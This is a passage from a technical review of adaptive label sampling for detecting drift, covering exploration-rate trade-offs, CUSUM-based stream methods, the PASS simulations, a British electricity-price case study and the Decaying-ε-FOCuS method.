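Both sides can be right, because a longer quiet period leaves the average delay about the same but increases the worst case. The exploration CUSUMs reset at zero, so the lead that a wrong stream builds up by chance settles at a stable average. But the method puts no upper limit on this lead, and a longer quiet period leaves more time for an extreme one. Veeravalli and colleagues use a stricter measure of delay than the one defined earlier. It includes these extreme leads because it takes the worst case over the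 data before the change as well as over the time of the change.

### The cost of a constant rate

After finding the right stream, a detector with a constant ε still uses that fraction of its observations for exploration. The evidence grows by (1 − ε)D per step instead of D, so confirmation takes 1/(1 − ε) times as long as it would for the oracle. This factor is 1.25 at ε = 0.2, 2 at ε = 0.5 and 10 at ε = 0.9. The factor is smaller if the alarm also uses exploration data, because exploration sometimes observes the changed stream. With ten streams and ε = 0.5, it falls from 2 to 1.8.

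Guaranteeing each stream a minimum sampling probability, as in Yi and Yang's design, also slows confirmation of a change. If each of ten streams must get at least 5% of the observations, the changed stream can get at most 55%, and confirmation takes at least 1.8 times as long as it would if that stream got them all.

This factor remains however large the ARL0 is, so a constant exploration rate can't reach the lower bound on detection delay. Kartzman and colleagues criticise the method of Gopalan and colleagues for this reason, and lower ε over time instead. Veeravalli and colleagues show that it is enough to explore in a fraction of steps that shrinks towards zero as ARL0 grows.

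For a factory, though, the factor is a small part of the delay. With ten streams, one observation per step, a shift of one standard deviation, ε = 0.2 and an ARL0 of 200, the formula gives a confirmation time of about 13.2 steps, of which the constant rate accounts for 2.6. But exploration takes 50 steps on average to first reach the changed stream. The two times are equal only at an ARL0 of about 485 million steps, which is 1.3 million years for a factory that checks once a day and 15 years for a sensor that takes a reading every second. The asymptotic argument for little exploration is therefore more relevant to fast sensors than to laboratory tests.

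A procedure that is optimal in the limit can also explore a lot in practice. Huang and colleagues treat the log-likelihood ratio of each reading as the reward in a multi-armed bandit problem. Their rule observes the stream whose average reward, plus a bonus for having few readings, is highest. It restarts every W steps so that old data do not slow detection. They prove that the delay approaches ln(ARL0)/D.

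After each restart, the rule has to observe every stream once. In the simulations, W is 8 ln(ln ARL0), rounded up, which gives 14 steps for an ARL0 of 200. With ten streams, at least ten of every 14 observations, or 71%, are therefore spent on covering the streams. At an ARL0 of one million, W is 22 and the share is still at least 45%. The share would fall below 10% only at an ARL0 with more than 116,000 digits. Despite this coverage, the method had the shortest delays in the comparison.

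Most of these results come from testing a sampling policy with one particular alarm rule, so a poor result may be due to either. Mei and Yakir (2025) separate the two by proving an asymptotic lower bound on the average delay when the policy chooses what to observe, and constructing an alarm rule that almost attains it for each policy that meets certain regularity conditions. The bound can therefore be used to rank sampling policies by the delay that each makes possible. In Liu's simulation with skewed data, for example, TRAS and random sampling used different charts, but a comparison of their bounds would not depend on the charts. However, a ranking that holds for a very large ARL0 may not hold for an ARL0 of 200.

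A continuous input space does not divide into K separate streams, and neighbouring points tend to change together. *FAST* (2026) studies a related case, in which a monitor observes an unknown function at a few locations per step, and tests its method on satellite data from a wildfire. The method estimates the shape of the change from recent observations, then chooses locations that should reveal it. As ARL0 grows, its delay comes within a factor 1/c of the lower bound, and the factor becomes 1 if the method always finds the best set of locations. As with ε, gathering less than the best information at each step lengthens the delay by a constant factor. The method assumes that the number of components in the change is known in advance.

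### A simple model of the best rate

A rough model that includes the time needed to find the drifted region gives a more useful estimate of the best exploration rate at an ordinary ARL0. Suppose again that the monitor gets M labels per step and the drift affects a fraction π of the input space. If all the labels were used for uniform exploration, the first one would land in the drifted region after a = 1/(Mπ) steps on average. If only a share ε of them is used this way, it takes a/ε steps on average.

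Suppose that one hit is enough to identify the region, and that all exploitation labels then fall inside it. If all M labels were exploitation labels, they would gather the necessary evidence in c = ln(ARL0)/(DM) steps. With a share 1 − ε, this takes c/(1 − ε), and so

detection delay ≈ a/ε + c/(1 − ε).

Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives a/ε² = c/(1 − ε)². The best exploration rate is therefore

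ε* = √a/(√a + √c).

With π = 1%, M = 20 and an ARL0 of 200, a is 5 steps. Increasing Δ from 1 to 3 reduces c from 0.53 to 0.059 steps and raises the best exploration rate from about 0.75 to 0.90. The table shows the detection delay in steps at several exploration rates.

| Exploration rate (ε) | Delay for Δ = 1 | Delay for Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| 0.2 | 25.7 | 25.1 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
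| 0.75 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 6.1 |

These rates are high because searching takes far more labels than confirming. Exploration needs 100 labels on average to get its first hit in a 1% region, whereas confirmation needs 10.6 labels for Δ = 1 and 1.2 for Δ = 3. Larger drift takes fewer labels to confirm but just as many to find, so it calls for more exploration.

The label budget has no effect on the best rate, because M appears in both a and c and cancels out. Raising ARL0 from 200 to 10,000 only lowers the best rate for Δ = 1 from 0.75 to 0.70. The affected share matters much more. For Δ = 1, the best rate falls from 0.91 when the drift covers 0.1% of the input space to 0.49 when it covers 10%.

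A team rarely knows π or Δ in advance, but the delay changes slowly near the best rate. For Δ = 1, any ε between 0.5 and 0.9 gives a delay within 26% of the minimum. Exploring too little increases the delay more than exploring too much, and at ε = 0.2 the delay is nearly three times the minimum.

The assumption that one hit identifies the region is reasonable for Δ = 3 but not for Δ = 1, where a drifted residual looks much like noise and the monitor has to follow up many false leads. Suppose that it investigates every exploration label with a residual more than one standard deviation above zero, and needs four more labels on average to dismiss a false lead. About 16% of clean labels have residuals that high, so each exploration label requires 0.63 follow-up labels on average. Exploitation can supply them only if ε is at most 0.61. For Δ = 3, the monitor could investigate only residuals above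 two standard deviations. If it took two labels to dismiss each false lead, the limit on ε would be 0.96.

Missed hits have the opposite effect. Under the same rule for Δ = 1, half of the drifted labels fall below the cut-off and prompt no follow-up, so the search takes twice as long. That alone would raise the best rate from 0.75 to 0.81, which is too high for exploitation to keep up. The best rate the model gives for weak drift is therefore probably too high.

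The model also assumes that exploration does not affect the alarm threshold. In the thick-sheet example, less exploration meant that more labels came from noisy welds, which required a higher threshold. This effect favours a higher exploration rate than the model gives.

### When exploitation also explores

The assumption with the largest effect is that exploitation never finds the drifted region by chance. Before a drift, the largest residuals reflect only noise. If the noise is similar everywhere, these residuals are scattered over the whole input space, so exploitation collects labels all over it too.

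Let r measure how well exploitation covers the space while nothing is wrong. At r = 1, an exploitation label is as likely as a uniform exploration label to land in a newly drifted region, and at r = 0 it never lands there. The search time becomes a/(ε + r(1 − ε)), and the confirmation time is unchanged. The table gives the total delay for Δ = 1 with the same values as above.

| Coverage by exploitation (r) | Delay at ε = 0 | Delay at ε = 0.2 | Delay at ε = 0.5 | Delay at ε = 0.75 | Best ε |
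|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no detection | 25.7 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 0 |

At r = 0.8, explicit exploration shortens the delay by at most about 3%. At r = 1, any explicit exploration lengthens the delay, because the search takes five steps regardless of ε and exploration leaves fewer labels for confirmation.

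One such rule in the stream literature observes a single stream until its CUSUM either reaches the alarm threshold or falls back to zero, and moves to the next stream if it falls to zero. The rule has no exploration rate. Halme and Koivunen report that its detection delay stays within a bounded amount of the best possible as ARL0 grows.

Because of the resets, the rule keeps moving from stream to stream. When tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, it spends an average of 1.9 observations on an unchanged stream, so a round of ten streams takes about 19 steps. Exploration at ε = 0.2 samples each stream every 50 steps on average. The rule leaves a changed stream too early on 47% of its visits, but it returns in the next round.

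This rule can be slow to detect a change when several streams change by different amounts. In the simulations of Huang and colleagues, two of ten streams shifted by 0.1 standard deviations and another shifted by 1. Evidence accumulates a hundred times more slowly in the weakly changed streams than in the strongly changed one, but it still grows on average, so the rule can stay on a weakly changed stream and never reach the other. The rule took longer to detect a change than observing all ten streams in turn.

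PASS should have r close to 1 before a drift if the noise and the model's fit are uniform across the input space, because its exploitation labels then fall near past labels from all over that space. The ε-greedy detector of Gopalan and colleagues gets little benefit from such coverage, because it uses only exploration data to identify the changed stream, even when exploitation also observes that stream. The variant that uses all the data detected changes faster, by an eighth with ten locations and by a quarter with 25.

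Persistent noise or misfit lowers r. In the thick-sheet example with ε = 0.5, about 29% of exploitation labels go to the noisy welds, so r is about 0.7 for the rest of the input space. The best rate for Δ = 1 is then 0.5, which shortens the delay by about 10% compared with no exploration. A strong false lead or an unrepaired earlier drift can lower r much further. The affected region can receive nearly all the exploitation labels, which brings r close to 0 at a time when a second drift may begin elsewhere.

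## Adaptive and random sampling compared in experiments

How much explicit exploration a monitor needs depends on how well exploitation covers the input space, which can partly be measured. The fullest measurements for a continuous input space come from simulations in which Pyeon and colleagues tested PASS on artificial drifts whose location, size and start time they knew.

### The simulated drifts

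The experiments used four standard test functions with normal noise added to the outcomes: Branin (two inputs), Ishigami (three), Friedman (five) and Linkletter (eight). The model fitted to each was a spline regression with pairwise interactions for the first three functions and an ordinary linear regression for Linkletter.

PASS then monitored the model with 20 labels per step. At step 30, all outcomes inside a randomly placed box covering 1%, 2% or 3% of the input space rose by Δ noise standard deviations, with Δ between 1 and 3. Pyeon and colleagues calibrated every method to an ARL0 of 200 steps and averaged each delay over 100 runs.

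The eight-input test is easier than its number of inputs suggests. Its function, Linkletter, is a weighted sum in which the largest weight is 0.2 and each later weight is half the one before. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, the function varies by less than 0.4, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. There is almost no variation for the model to predict wrongly, so the test provides little evidence about complicated models with many inputs.

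Poor model fit is unlikely to have hidden the drift in the other functions. This was a concern because Friedman has very little noise for its range, so even a slightly poor fit could have swamped the drift. At ε = 0.2, with a 3% region and Δ = 3, the mean delays for the four functions were 7.01, 6.96, 7.04 and 6.99 steps. Such close agreement would be unlikely if misfit had been large in one model and absent in another.

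### Sampling policy and chart

With a 1% region and the log-variance chart, PASS at ε = 0.5 had a mean delay 38.62% shorter than uniform random sampling over the input space. The saving is substantial, but the estimate is not precise to two decimal places, because the standard error of a single PASS delay in this comparison was 6 to 10% of its mean. If the average saving applies at Δ = 2, where PASS took about 47 steps, random sampling would have needed about 77 steps, or roughly 1,540 labels instead of 950.

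The second comparison used the score-vector monitor, which charts the average gradient of the log-likelihood. When both used uniform sampling, it was often slower than the log-variance chart, and its delay fell only mildly as Δ grew. When Pyeon and colleagues combined the score-vector monitor with their own sampling policy at ε = 0.5, the mean delay fell by 50.38%.

In both comparisons the chart stayed the same and only the sampling changed. Changing the chart under PASS made much less difference, at least between the two residual charts. The top-r and log-variance charts had nearly the same delays, with overlapping confidence intervals, under both abrupt and incremental drift. Pyeon and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the sampling.

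That seems right for these two charts, but the choice of chart still matters. The 50% saving is relative to a slow baseline, and on the Branin function the improved score monitor came close to PASS with the log-variance chart only when Δ was below 2.

Huang and colleagues found a similar result in 2026. They simulated ten streams under several noise distributions, with 200,000 runs per setting, and compared detection delays at equal ARL0s. When they sampled the streams in turn, delays were much longer with a separate statistic for each stream than with one combined statistic. The difference was small under their adaptive rule, which samples streams with strong recent evidence of a change more often. This is probably because adaptive sampling takes most of its readings from one stream after a change, so the separate and combined statistics use nearly the same data.

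Huang and colleagues also ran a test in which the monitor did not know the distributions before or after the change. The two methods used the same alarm rule and differed only in how they chose streams. The adaptive method detected the change faster, and its lead grew with the required ARL0. In one respect this is cleaner evidence for adaptive sampling than the PASS comparison, because it covers a range of false alarm rates, not just one. But it involves ten separate streams, and no independent team appears to have repeated the PASS simulations.

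### Delay at three exploration rates

Pyeon and colleagues ran PASS with the log-variance chart at ε = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They tested each kind of drift in 60 settings, which combined four functions, three affected shares and five drift sizes. The table shows some of these settings, including several in which the usual order reverses. Delays are in steps, with standard errors in brackets.

| Drift | Inputs | π | Δ | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
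|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 2 | 1% | 1.0 | 120.15 (9.63) | 146.57 (13.70) | 128.23 (11.76) |
| Abrupt | 3 | 1% | 2.5 | 26.30 (1.70) | 23.53 (1.64) | 43.09 (3.18) |
| Abrupt | 5 | 1% | 2.0 | 38.59 (2.87) | 54.21 (3.67) | 64.79 (4.48) |
| Abrupt | 8 | 1% | 1.0 | 110.44 (8.71) | 123.60 (12.62) | 180.12 (18.65) |
| Abrupt | 8 | 1% | 1.5 | 67.57 (4.45) | 76.14 (5.88) | 129.06 (12.28) |
| Abrupt | 8 | 1% | 3.0 | 19.22 (1.47) | 20.75 (1.56) | 29.41 (2.15) |
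| Abrupt | 8 | 2% | 1.5 | 52.07 (3.45) | 51.31 (3.75) | 81.48 (7.83) |
| Abrupt | 8 | 3% | 3.0 | 6.99 (0.56) | 6.79 (0.52) | 8.60 (0.74) |
| Incremental | 3 | 1% | 1.0 | 142.30 (13.48) | 132.13 (14.04) | 203.61 (17.37) |
| Incremental | 8 | 1% | 1.5 | 74.01 (4.27) | 85.07 (6.53) | 124.28 (11.28) |
| Incremental | 8 | 1% | 3.0 | 35.76 (1.39) | 37.60 (1.89) | 48.96 (2.57) |
| Incremental | 5 | 2% | 1.5 | 65.50 (3.87) | 65.23 (3.79) | 77.94 (5.65) |
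| Incremental | 8 | 3% | 1.0 | 86.10 (6.17) | 83.30 (6.62) | 129.48 (11.64) |
| Incremental | 2 | 3% | 3.0 | 24.93 (0.71) | 24.34 (0.84) | 25.68 (1.11) |

An exploration rate of ε = 0.2 had the shortest mean delay in 54 of the 60 settings under abrupt drift and in 45 of the 60 under incremental drift. A rate of 0.5 was best in the remaining settings, and 0.8 was never the best.

Under abrupt drift, 0.8 was slower than 0.2 by more than 1.96 combined standard errors, the usual 95% criterion, in 56 of the 60 settings, which is strong evidence against 0.8. The evidence for choosing 0.2 over 0.5 is weaker, because the difference met that criterion in only 12 settings, though all 12 favoured 0.2. In the eight-input case with a 1% region and Δ = 1.5, the two differed by 8.6 steps with a combined standard error of 7.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

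The results vary less when averaged over functions and drift sizes. The next table shows the average increase in delay when the exploration rate is raised above 0.2.

| Affected share (π) | Abrupt, ε = 0.5 | Abrupt, ε = 0.8 | Incremental, ε = 0.5 | Incremental, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 59% | 10% | 41% |
| 2% | 11% | 49% | 8% | 34% |
| 3% | 9% | 40% | 3% | 21% |

These averages and the 38.62% saving at ε = 0.5 suggest that, under abrupt drift in a 1% region, PASS saves about 47% over random sampling at ε = 0.2 and about 16% at ε = 0.8. The saving at ε = 0.8 suggests that exploitation helps even when it gets only four of the 20 labels.

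Incremental drift took longer to detect than abrupt drift of the same final size, by an average of 11 to 17 steps at ε = 0.2 and π = 1%. This is about the expected delay, because a drift that builds up evenly over 30 steps has the same cumulative effect as an abrupt drift that starts 15 steps later. With the largest regions and shifts, PASS raised the alarm before the drift was complete.

Pyeon and colleagues say that under incremental drift in a 3% region, the advantage often shifts towards ε = 0.5, because a lower rate may use too many labels on temporary spikes in the residuals. This explanation is plausible, but each rate did better in ten of the 20 settings and the average difference was 3%, so the data are at least as consistent with no difference between the rates.

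### The recommended range

Based on these results, Pyeon and colleagues recommend an exploration rate of about 0.2 to 0.5 and advise against rates of 0.8 or more. They suggest the lower end for weak drift in small regions, where repeated labels near a suspicious point matter most, and the upper end for strong or widespread drift, or when the residuals are not very informative.

The lower end of the advised range is well supported. Contrary to what the advice implies, a higher rate rarely detected strong or widespread drift sooner, though its drawbacks were smaller in those cases. A team that wants broader coverage for another reason, such as the chance that several regions will drift, gives up little by raising the rate if it expects large drifts, but more if it expects small ones.

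They also warn that a very high rate is often ineffective with many inputs, because it spreads exploration over too many regions. In a 1% region, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthened the delay by an average of 40% with two inputs and 71% with eight, which fits the warning. However, the function also changed with the number of inputs, so the number of inputs may not be the cause. The boxes also had the same volume in every case, so a uniformly drawn label was equally likely to land in them regardless of the number of inputs.

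At ε = 0.2, the delay barely depended on the number of inputs. For π = 1% and Δ = 3, it was 17.8 steps with two inputs and 19.2 with eight. This is surprising because, with eight inputs and the suggested starting value of the noise width h, few follow-up points stay inside the region. Pyeon and colleagues say they chose h to work for regions of at least 1%, and the result suggests that with eight inputs they used an h well below the suggested starting value.

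### Delays close to the false alarm time

The longest mean delays in the table are close to the ARL0 of 200 steps, so they hardly count as detections. With eight inputs, π = 1%, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.8, the mean delay was 180 steps, with a 95% interval from about 144 to 217. With three inputs and incremental drift, the mean delay at ε = 0.8 was 204 steps, which is no better than chance.

Chance alarms also affect the shorter delays, and they make the difference between exploration rates look smaller than it is. In the eight-input case with π = 1% and Δ = 1.5, the delay of 67.57 steps at ε = 0.2 corresponds to an alarm rate of 1.48% per step. Chance alone contributes 0.5%, so drift accounts for 0.98%, or one alarm in about 102 steps. At ε = 0.8, the total rate is 0.77%, and drift accounts for only 0.27%, or one alarm in about 364 steps.

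The calculation assumes constant alarm rates, which is only roughly true while PASS is still building up evidence. It suggests that the drift itself takes about 3.6 times as long to cause an alarm at the higher rate, although the measured delays differ by a factor of only 1.9. Accidental alarms may also explain why the penalty for ε = 0.8 was smaller at Δ = 1 than at Δ = 1.5, because how the monitor chooses its labels matters less when most alarms are accidental.

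The spread of the delays is consistent with this explanation. In the same case, the standard deviation, which is ten times the standard error for 100 runs, was about 123 steps at ε = 0.8. This is close to the mean of 129, as expected when alarms arrive at random. At ε = 0.2, the standard deviation was about 45 steps and the mean was 68.

In a 1% region under abrupt drift, ε = 0.2 had the smallest standard error of the three exploration rates in 19 of 20 settings. This suggests that the low rate's good average does not mask a few runs in which PASS never found the region, since such runs would have inflated the standard error.

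### Why the simple model predicted more exploration

Under the simple model of search and confirmation, the best exploration rate for a 1% region was 0.75 for Δ = 1 and 0.90 for Δ = 3, but in the simulations a rate of 0.2 worked best. The table compares the model's predicted delays with the measured delays for abrupt drift, averaged over the four functions.

| Exploration rate (ε) | Model, Δ = 1 | Measured, Δ = 1 | Model, Δ = 3 | Measured, Δ = 3 |
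|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25.7 | 112.8 | 25.1 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 130.9 | 10.1 | 21.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 156.5 | 6.5 | 27.8 |

At ε = 0.2, PASS has four exploration labels per step, which take about 25 steps on average to land once in a 1% region. PASS raised the alarm after 17.6 steps, even though an alarm normally requires several drifted labels. The alarm also came sooner than the expected exploration wait in larger regions, after 10.3 steps against 12.5 at π = 2% and 7.0 against 8.3 at π = 3%. Exploitation must therefore have found the region on its own in many runs.

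The noise in the simulations was equally strong everywhere, so exploitation probably covered the input space almost as well as uniform sampling, leaving explicit exploration with little advantage in the search. An exploration rate of 0.2 can therefore work for PASS but be too low for the stream detector of Gopalan and colleagues, which searches using only its exploration data.

The model's second error is that it underestimates how long confirmation takes. It assumes a statistic designed with the region and the size of the shift already known, so a drift of Δ = 1 takes only about 0.53 steps to confirm if all 20 labels fall inside the region. The log-variance chart is far less sensitive. Even in its best case, with half the labels inside, such a drift raises ln s² by only 0.67 of its normal standard deviation, and the formula ln(ARL0)/D gives about 24 steps. Replacing 0.53 with 24 in the model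 lowers the best exploration rate from 0.75 to about 0.3, even if exploitation never finds the region by chance.

This correction does little for strong drift. At Δ = 3, the chart's best case takes less than one step, and the best rate only falls from 0.90 to about 0.7. The coverage provided by exploitation must therefore explain most of the disagreement when drift is strong.

PASS also needs time to reach that best case. Suppose it has stored 600 clean labels when the first label from a region with Δ = 1.5 arrives. At ε = 0.2, its 16 exploitation draws per step have a combined 8.3% chance of selecting that label, so the first follow-up comes after about 12 steps. At ε = 0.8, there are only four draws per step, and the first follow-up comes after about 47 steps. Labels from the region accumulate slowly after the first one, and more exploitation draws speed up every stage of this process.

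The bound of Gopalan and colleagues, derived for the stream setting, overstates this effect. Its factor 1/(1 − ε) quadruples as ε rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but the measured delay in a 1% region rose by only 59%. The factor applies only to confirmation, whereas PASS also uses exploration labels in its alarm statistic.

The model also predicted the effect of region size in the wrong direction. In the simulations, the penalty for exploring heavily was largest in the smallest regions, whereas the model predicts that smaller regions need more exploration because they are harder to find but no harder to confirm.

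A small region is also harder to confirm. At ε = 0.8, the 16 exploration labels include an average of 0.48 drifted ones per step if the region covers 3% of the space, but only 0.16 if it covers 1%. Pyeon and colleagues point out that exploration alone supplies a fair amount of the evidence in the larger region. In the smaller one, several drifted labels rarely arrive close together unless exploitation samples the region again. Their choice of h, which suited regions of 1%, probably also helped exploitation there.

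The smallest share in the simulations was 1%, and the reversal may not continue below that. A 1% region usually contains a few stored labels before the drift begins, and exploitation can start from them. A 0.01% region usually contains none, so PASS could reach it only through exploration or through a follow-up from nearby that happened to land there.

### British electricity prices in 2022

Pyeon and colleagues also tested PASS on real data from the British electricity market. Their model predicted the day-ahead price from the hour of the day and the share of power from solar panels. In 2020, prices were lower when there was more solar power. This relation weakened or disappeared during the energy crisis of 2022, so the same inputs no longer corresponded to the same price.

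The market sets 48 half-hourly prices a day. The study assumed that the monitor could buy only eight of them, a limit that might apply to more detailed data sold by subscription. It compared PASS at ε = 0.5 with uniform random sampling of eight prices and with the use of all 48. Each method averaged the largest half of the absolute residuals from the day's labels, tracked that average with an EWMA, and used a threshold set by bootstrap simulations on the 2020 data.

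PASS raised alarms around 9 March and 16 August 2022, much like the monitor that used every price. Random sampling detected only the August change. In the ten days before each alarm, PASS had concentrated its labels around 16:00 to 17:00, when the 2022 prices differed most from those in 2020.

The result is encouraging because PASS used a sixth of the data and still identified the right part of the day. Random sampling could miss such a change because eight random choices out of 48 include at least one of the two half-hours between 16:00 and 17:00 on only 31% of days. Even then, averaging the four largest residuals dilutes its effect.

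The study covers only one historical series, and nobody knows the true date of the change, so the detection delay cannot be calculated. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February, 13 days before the first alarm, but gas and electricity had already become much more expensive during 2021. If the relation between solar power and prices had broken down by January, all three monitors detected the change late.

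The alarms are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a monitor with a threshold that allows roughly one false alarm in 200 days would raise an average of 1.8 alarms a year even without drift. The agreement with full monitoring and the visible change around 17:00 make it unlikely that both alarms occurred by chance, although a brief spike in prices could have triggered both monitors.

The only difference between the results of PASS and random sampling is that random sampling missed the March change. On another run, random sampling might have caught it with a different eight prices a day, or PASS might have missed it. Repeating both policies a few hundred times on the same prices would show how often each one detects the change. This would cost almost nothing, since all the prices are public.

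*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026), another experiment with real data, varied the number of labels over time rather than where they were taken. Its classifier recognises internet-connected devices from their network traffic. The reference policy labelled a uniform random 0.1% of the traffic in every evaluation window. Labelling less in every window made the classifier noticeably worse. Adjusting the rate to the observed change in the devices' behaviour kept performance close to the reference with fewer labels. The experiment measured the accuracy of a classifier that kept learning, so it supports adaptive labelling in general but gives no evidence about detection delay or ε.

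### Conditions that the simulations left out

The lowest exploration rate in the PASS simulations, 0.2, usually performed best, so the best rate for these drifts may be lower still. Halme and Koivunen describe a Bayesian result that gives some support for this. For the related task of finding one affected stream as quickly as possible, the rule that leaves a stream only when its CUSUM resets to zero is exactly optimal, and it has no exploration rate. PASS has no such reset, so setting ε to zero would not be enough to reproduce this behaviour.

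Each simulation also had only one drifted region. Suppose a team leaves an earlier drift of Δ = 3 unrepaired, and the store holds 200 labels from it and 600 clean ones. The old region then has 77% of the weight. If the only follow-ups that count as covering the rest of the space are those from clean labels, the first label in a new 1% region would arrive after about 13 steps at ε = 0.2, 8 at ε = 0.5 and 6 at ε = 0.8. Follow-up would also be slower, because the new label would share the weight with 200 old ones. Pyeon and colleagues suggest a higher rate when several regions may drift, but did not test it.

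A more serious limitation is that the simulated drift starts early. The advantage of low exploration rates in the simulation depends on quick follow-up of drifted labels, and quick follow-up becomes rarer as the store of labels grows. The advantage may therefore shrink or vanish in an old deployment unless the team discards old labels.

Kartzman and colleagues ran this test on a stream method, simulating ten streams with a shift of one standard deviation that began at step 0, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. At their lowest threshold, the detection delay was 3.01, 2.99, 3.00 and 3.01 times the theoretical minimum, so the length of the quiet period made no visible difference. Their statistic uses only the readings since the most likely start of a change, so older readings cannot dilute it. The thresholds were far higher than any factory would use. PASS could easily be tested with the same range of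 starting times.

The simulations also do not show how ε affects false alarms. Pyeon and colleagues calibrated every condition to the same ARL0, which makes their comparison of delays fair, but they do not report how much the threshold changed with ε. It may have changed very little because the noise was equal everywhere. In a process with noisy regions, as in the thick-sheet example, a lower ε needs a higher threshold, which would reduce the advantage of ε = 0.2.

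## Changing the exploration rate while the monitor runs

A constant exploration rate ε is a compromise between covering the input space and checking suspect regions for drift. While there is no drift, every label can go towards coverage. Once a region looks suspect, labelling more points there is the fastest way to find out whether it has drifted. A monitor could avoid this compromise by lowering ε at that point.

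The simple model of search and confirmation shows how much time changing the exploration rate could save. Let a be the search time if all labels explore, and c the confirmation time if all labels exploit. The best constant rate gives a delay of (√a + √c)² = a + c + 2√(ac). A monitor that explored with every label until the first hit, and exploited with every label afterwards, would have a delay of only a + c. For drift in 1% of the input space, with 20 labels per step and an ARL0 of 200, switching cuts the delay from 8.8 steps to 5.5 for Δ = 1, and from 6.1 to 5.1 for Δ = 3. The saving is smaller if exploitation sometimes finds new drift by chance.

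A monitor can't simply stop exploring at the first sign of a change, because noise produces false signs and exploration would end almost immediately. A usable rule also has to raise the exploration rate again when a suspected change turns out to be false, as TRAS and TSSRP do through their rankings. Pyeon and colleagues keep ε fixed throughout each run of PASS, so the evidence on changing it comes from stream monitoring, bandit problems and customs inspection.

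### A rate that falls as the suspicion ages

Kartzman and colleagues' Decaying-ε-FOCuS method lowers ε over time. It observes one of K streams per step and looks for a shift in the mean of one of them. Unlike TRAS, it needs no minimum shift size.

The method computes a likelihood-ratio statistic T for each stream. For every n, it sums the latest n standardized readings, squares the sum and divides by 2n. The result is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a shift that began n readings ago and equals the average of those readings. T is the largest result over all n, and the n that gives it marks the most likely start of a change. For example, if a stream's readings are 0.2, −0.5, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.3, the latest three add up to 3.6, which gives 3.6²/6 = 2.16. No other n gives more than 1.21, so T is 2.16 and the estimated change comes just before the 1.4.

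Checking every possible start would take longer at each step. FOCuS, an existing algorithm, avoids this by discarding starts that can no longer become the most likely one. At each step, the method then does the following:

1. It finds the stream with the largest T and the number of steps, s, since the estimated start of that stream's change.
2. It sets ε = min(1, K/s^(1/3)).
3. With probability ε it observes a random stream, and otherwise the leading one.
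4. It updates that stream's T and raises an alarm if T has reached the threshold.

Because of the cube root, the expected number of exploration steps in the first n steps after a change is at most 1.5Kn^(2/3), provided the estimated start is right. If the delay becomes eight times as long, the exploration within it grows only fourfold. Exploration therefore takes up a smaller share of a longer delay, whereas under a constant ε its share stays the same.

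A faster decay would further reduce the number of exploration steps, but the changed stream must get enough readings to rank first. Kartzman and colleagues prove that with the cube root, the expected number of exploitation steps spent on the wrong stream is finite and does not depend on the threshold.

They call the method approximately optimal because the ratio of its delay to the lower bound, ln(ARL0)/D, approaches 1 as ARL0 grows without limit. The proof covers a change at step 0, which is the worst time for a CUSUM on a single stream, but they do not show that it is the worst time for a method that switches between streams. One step of the proof replaces the estimated change time with the estimate from a CUSUM given the size of the shift, because the two estimates behave alike in the limit. The result does not establish how large ARL0 must be before the ratio is close to 1.

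### Ten streams at a practical threshold

Under the formula, ε stays at 1 until K³ steps after the estimated change. With ten streams, that is 1,000 steps, and ε falls to 0.5 only at 8,000 steps and to 0.2 at 125,000. With 100 streams, ε stays at 1 for a million steps.

Kartzman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to the logarithm of the required ARL0. For an ARL0 of 3,000, that is about 8.0, which gave a measured ARL0 of 2,813 in their simulations with ten streams. A shift of one standard deviation adds an average of 0.5 per reading, so an alarm takes about 16 readings from the changed stream. Uniform sampling of ten streams takes about 160 steps to collect them. The exploration rate would still be 1, so the method would sample uniformly at random between the change and the alarm and take ten times as long as an oracle.

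The estimated start of a change can be wrong. When nothing has changed, noise may produce a leading stream with an estimated start far in the past, which lowers ε unnecessarily. The effect is limited at this threshold. The estimated start cannot be earlier than the start of the run, so ε cannot fall below 0.5 in the first 8,000 steps, and only about 6% of runs last that long because the mean time to false alarm is about 2,800 steps.

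Smaller shifts leave more time for the rate to fall, but not enough to be useful. Detecting a shift of 0.25 standard deviations takes about 256 readings, or 2,560 steps of uniform sampling. If the changed stream led from the start, the falling rate would shorten this to about 1,800 steps, which is still more than half the ARL0. For a shift of one standard deviation, the threshold would have to exceed 50 for the rate to start falling before the alarm, which corresponds to an ARL0 of about 5 × 10²¹ steps.

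Another simulation by Kartzman and colleagues is consistent with this arithmetic. With the same threshold, 10 to 1,000 streams, and a change at step 500, the delay grew in proportion to the number of streams, as it does under uniform sampling.

Their main results use much higher thresholds. The table gives the ratio of the measured delay to the theoretical minimum for ten streams and a shift of one standard deviation at step 0. The last column is a prediction from the exploration schedule alone, assuming that the changed stream leads from the start. Under that assumption, the other streams take up 13.5n^(2/3) − 450 of the first n steps once n exceeds 1,000.

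| Threshold | Implied ARL0 in steps | Readings needed from the changed stream | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10⁴³⁴ | 2,000 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 5,000 | about 10²¹⁷¹ | 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.92 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁴³⁴³ | 20,000 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The near-perfect agreement means that scheduled exploration accounts for practically all the extra delay at these thresholds, and that finding the right stream adds almost none. The simulations confirm the theory well, but they don't indicate how a real monitor would perform, because even the lowest of these thresholds allows only one false alarm in 10⁴³⁴ steps, which is far stricter than any real monitor needs.

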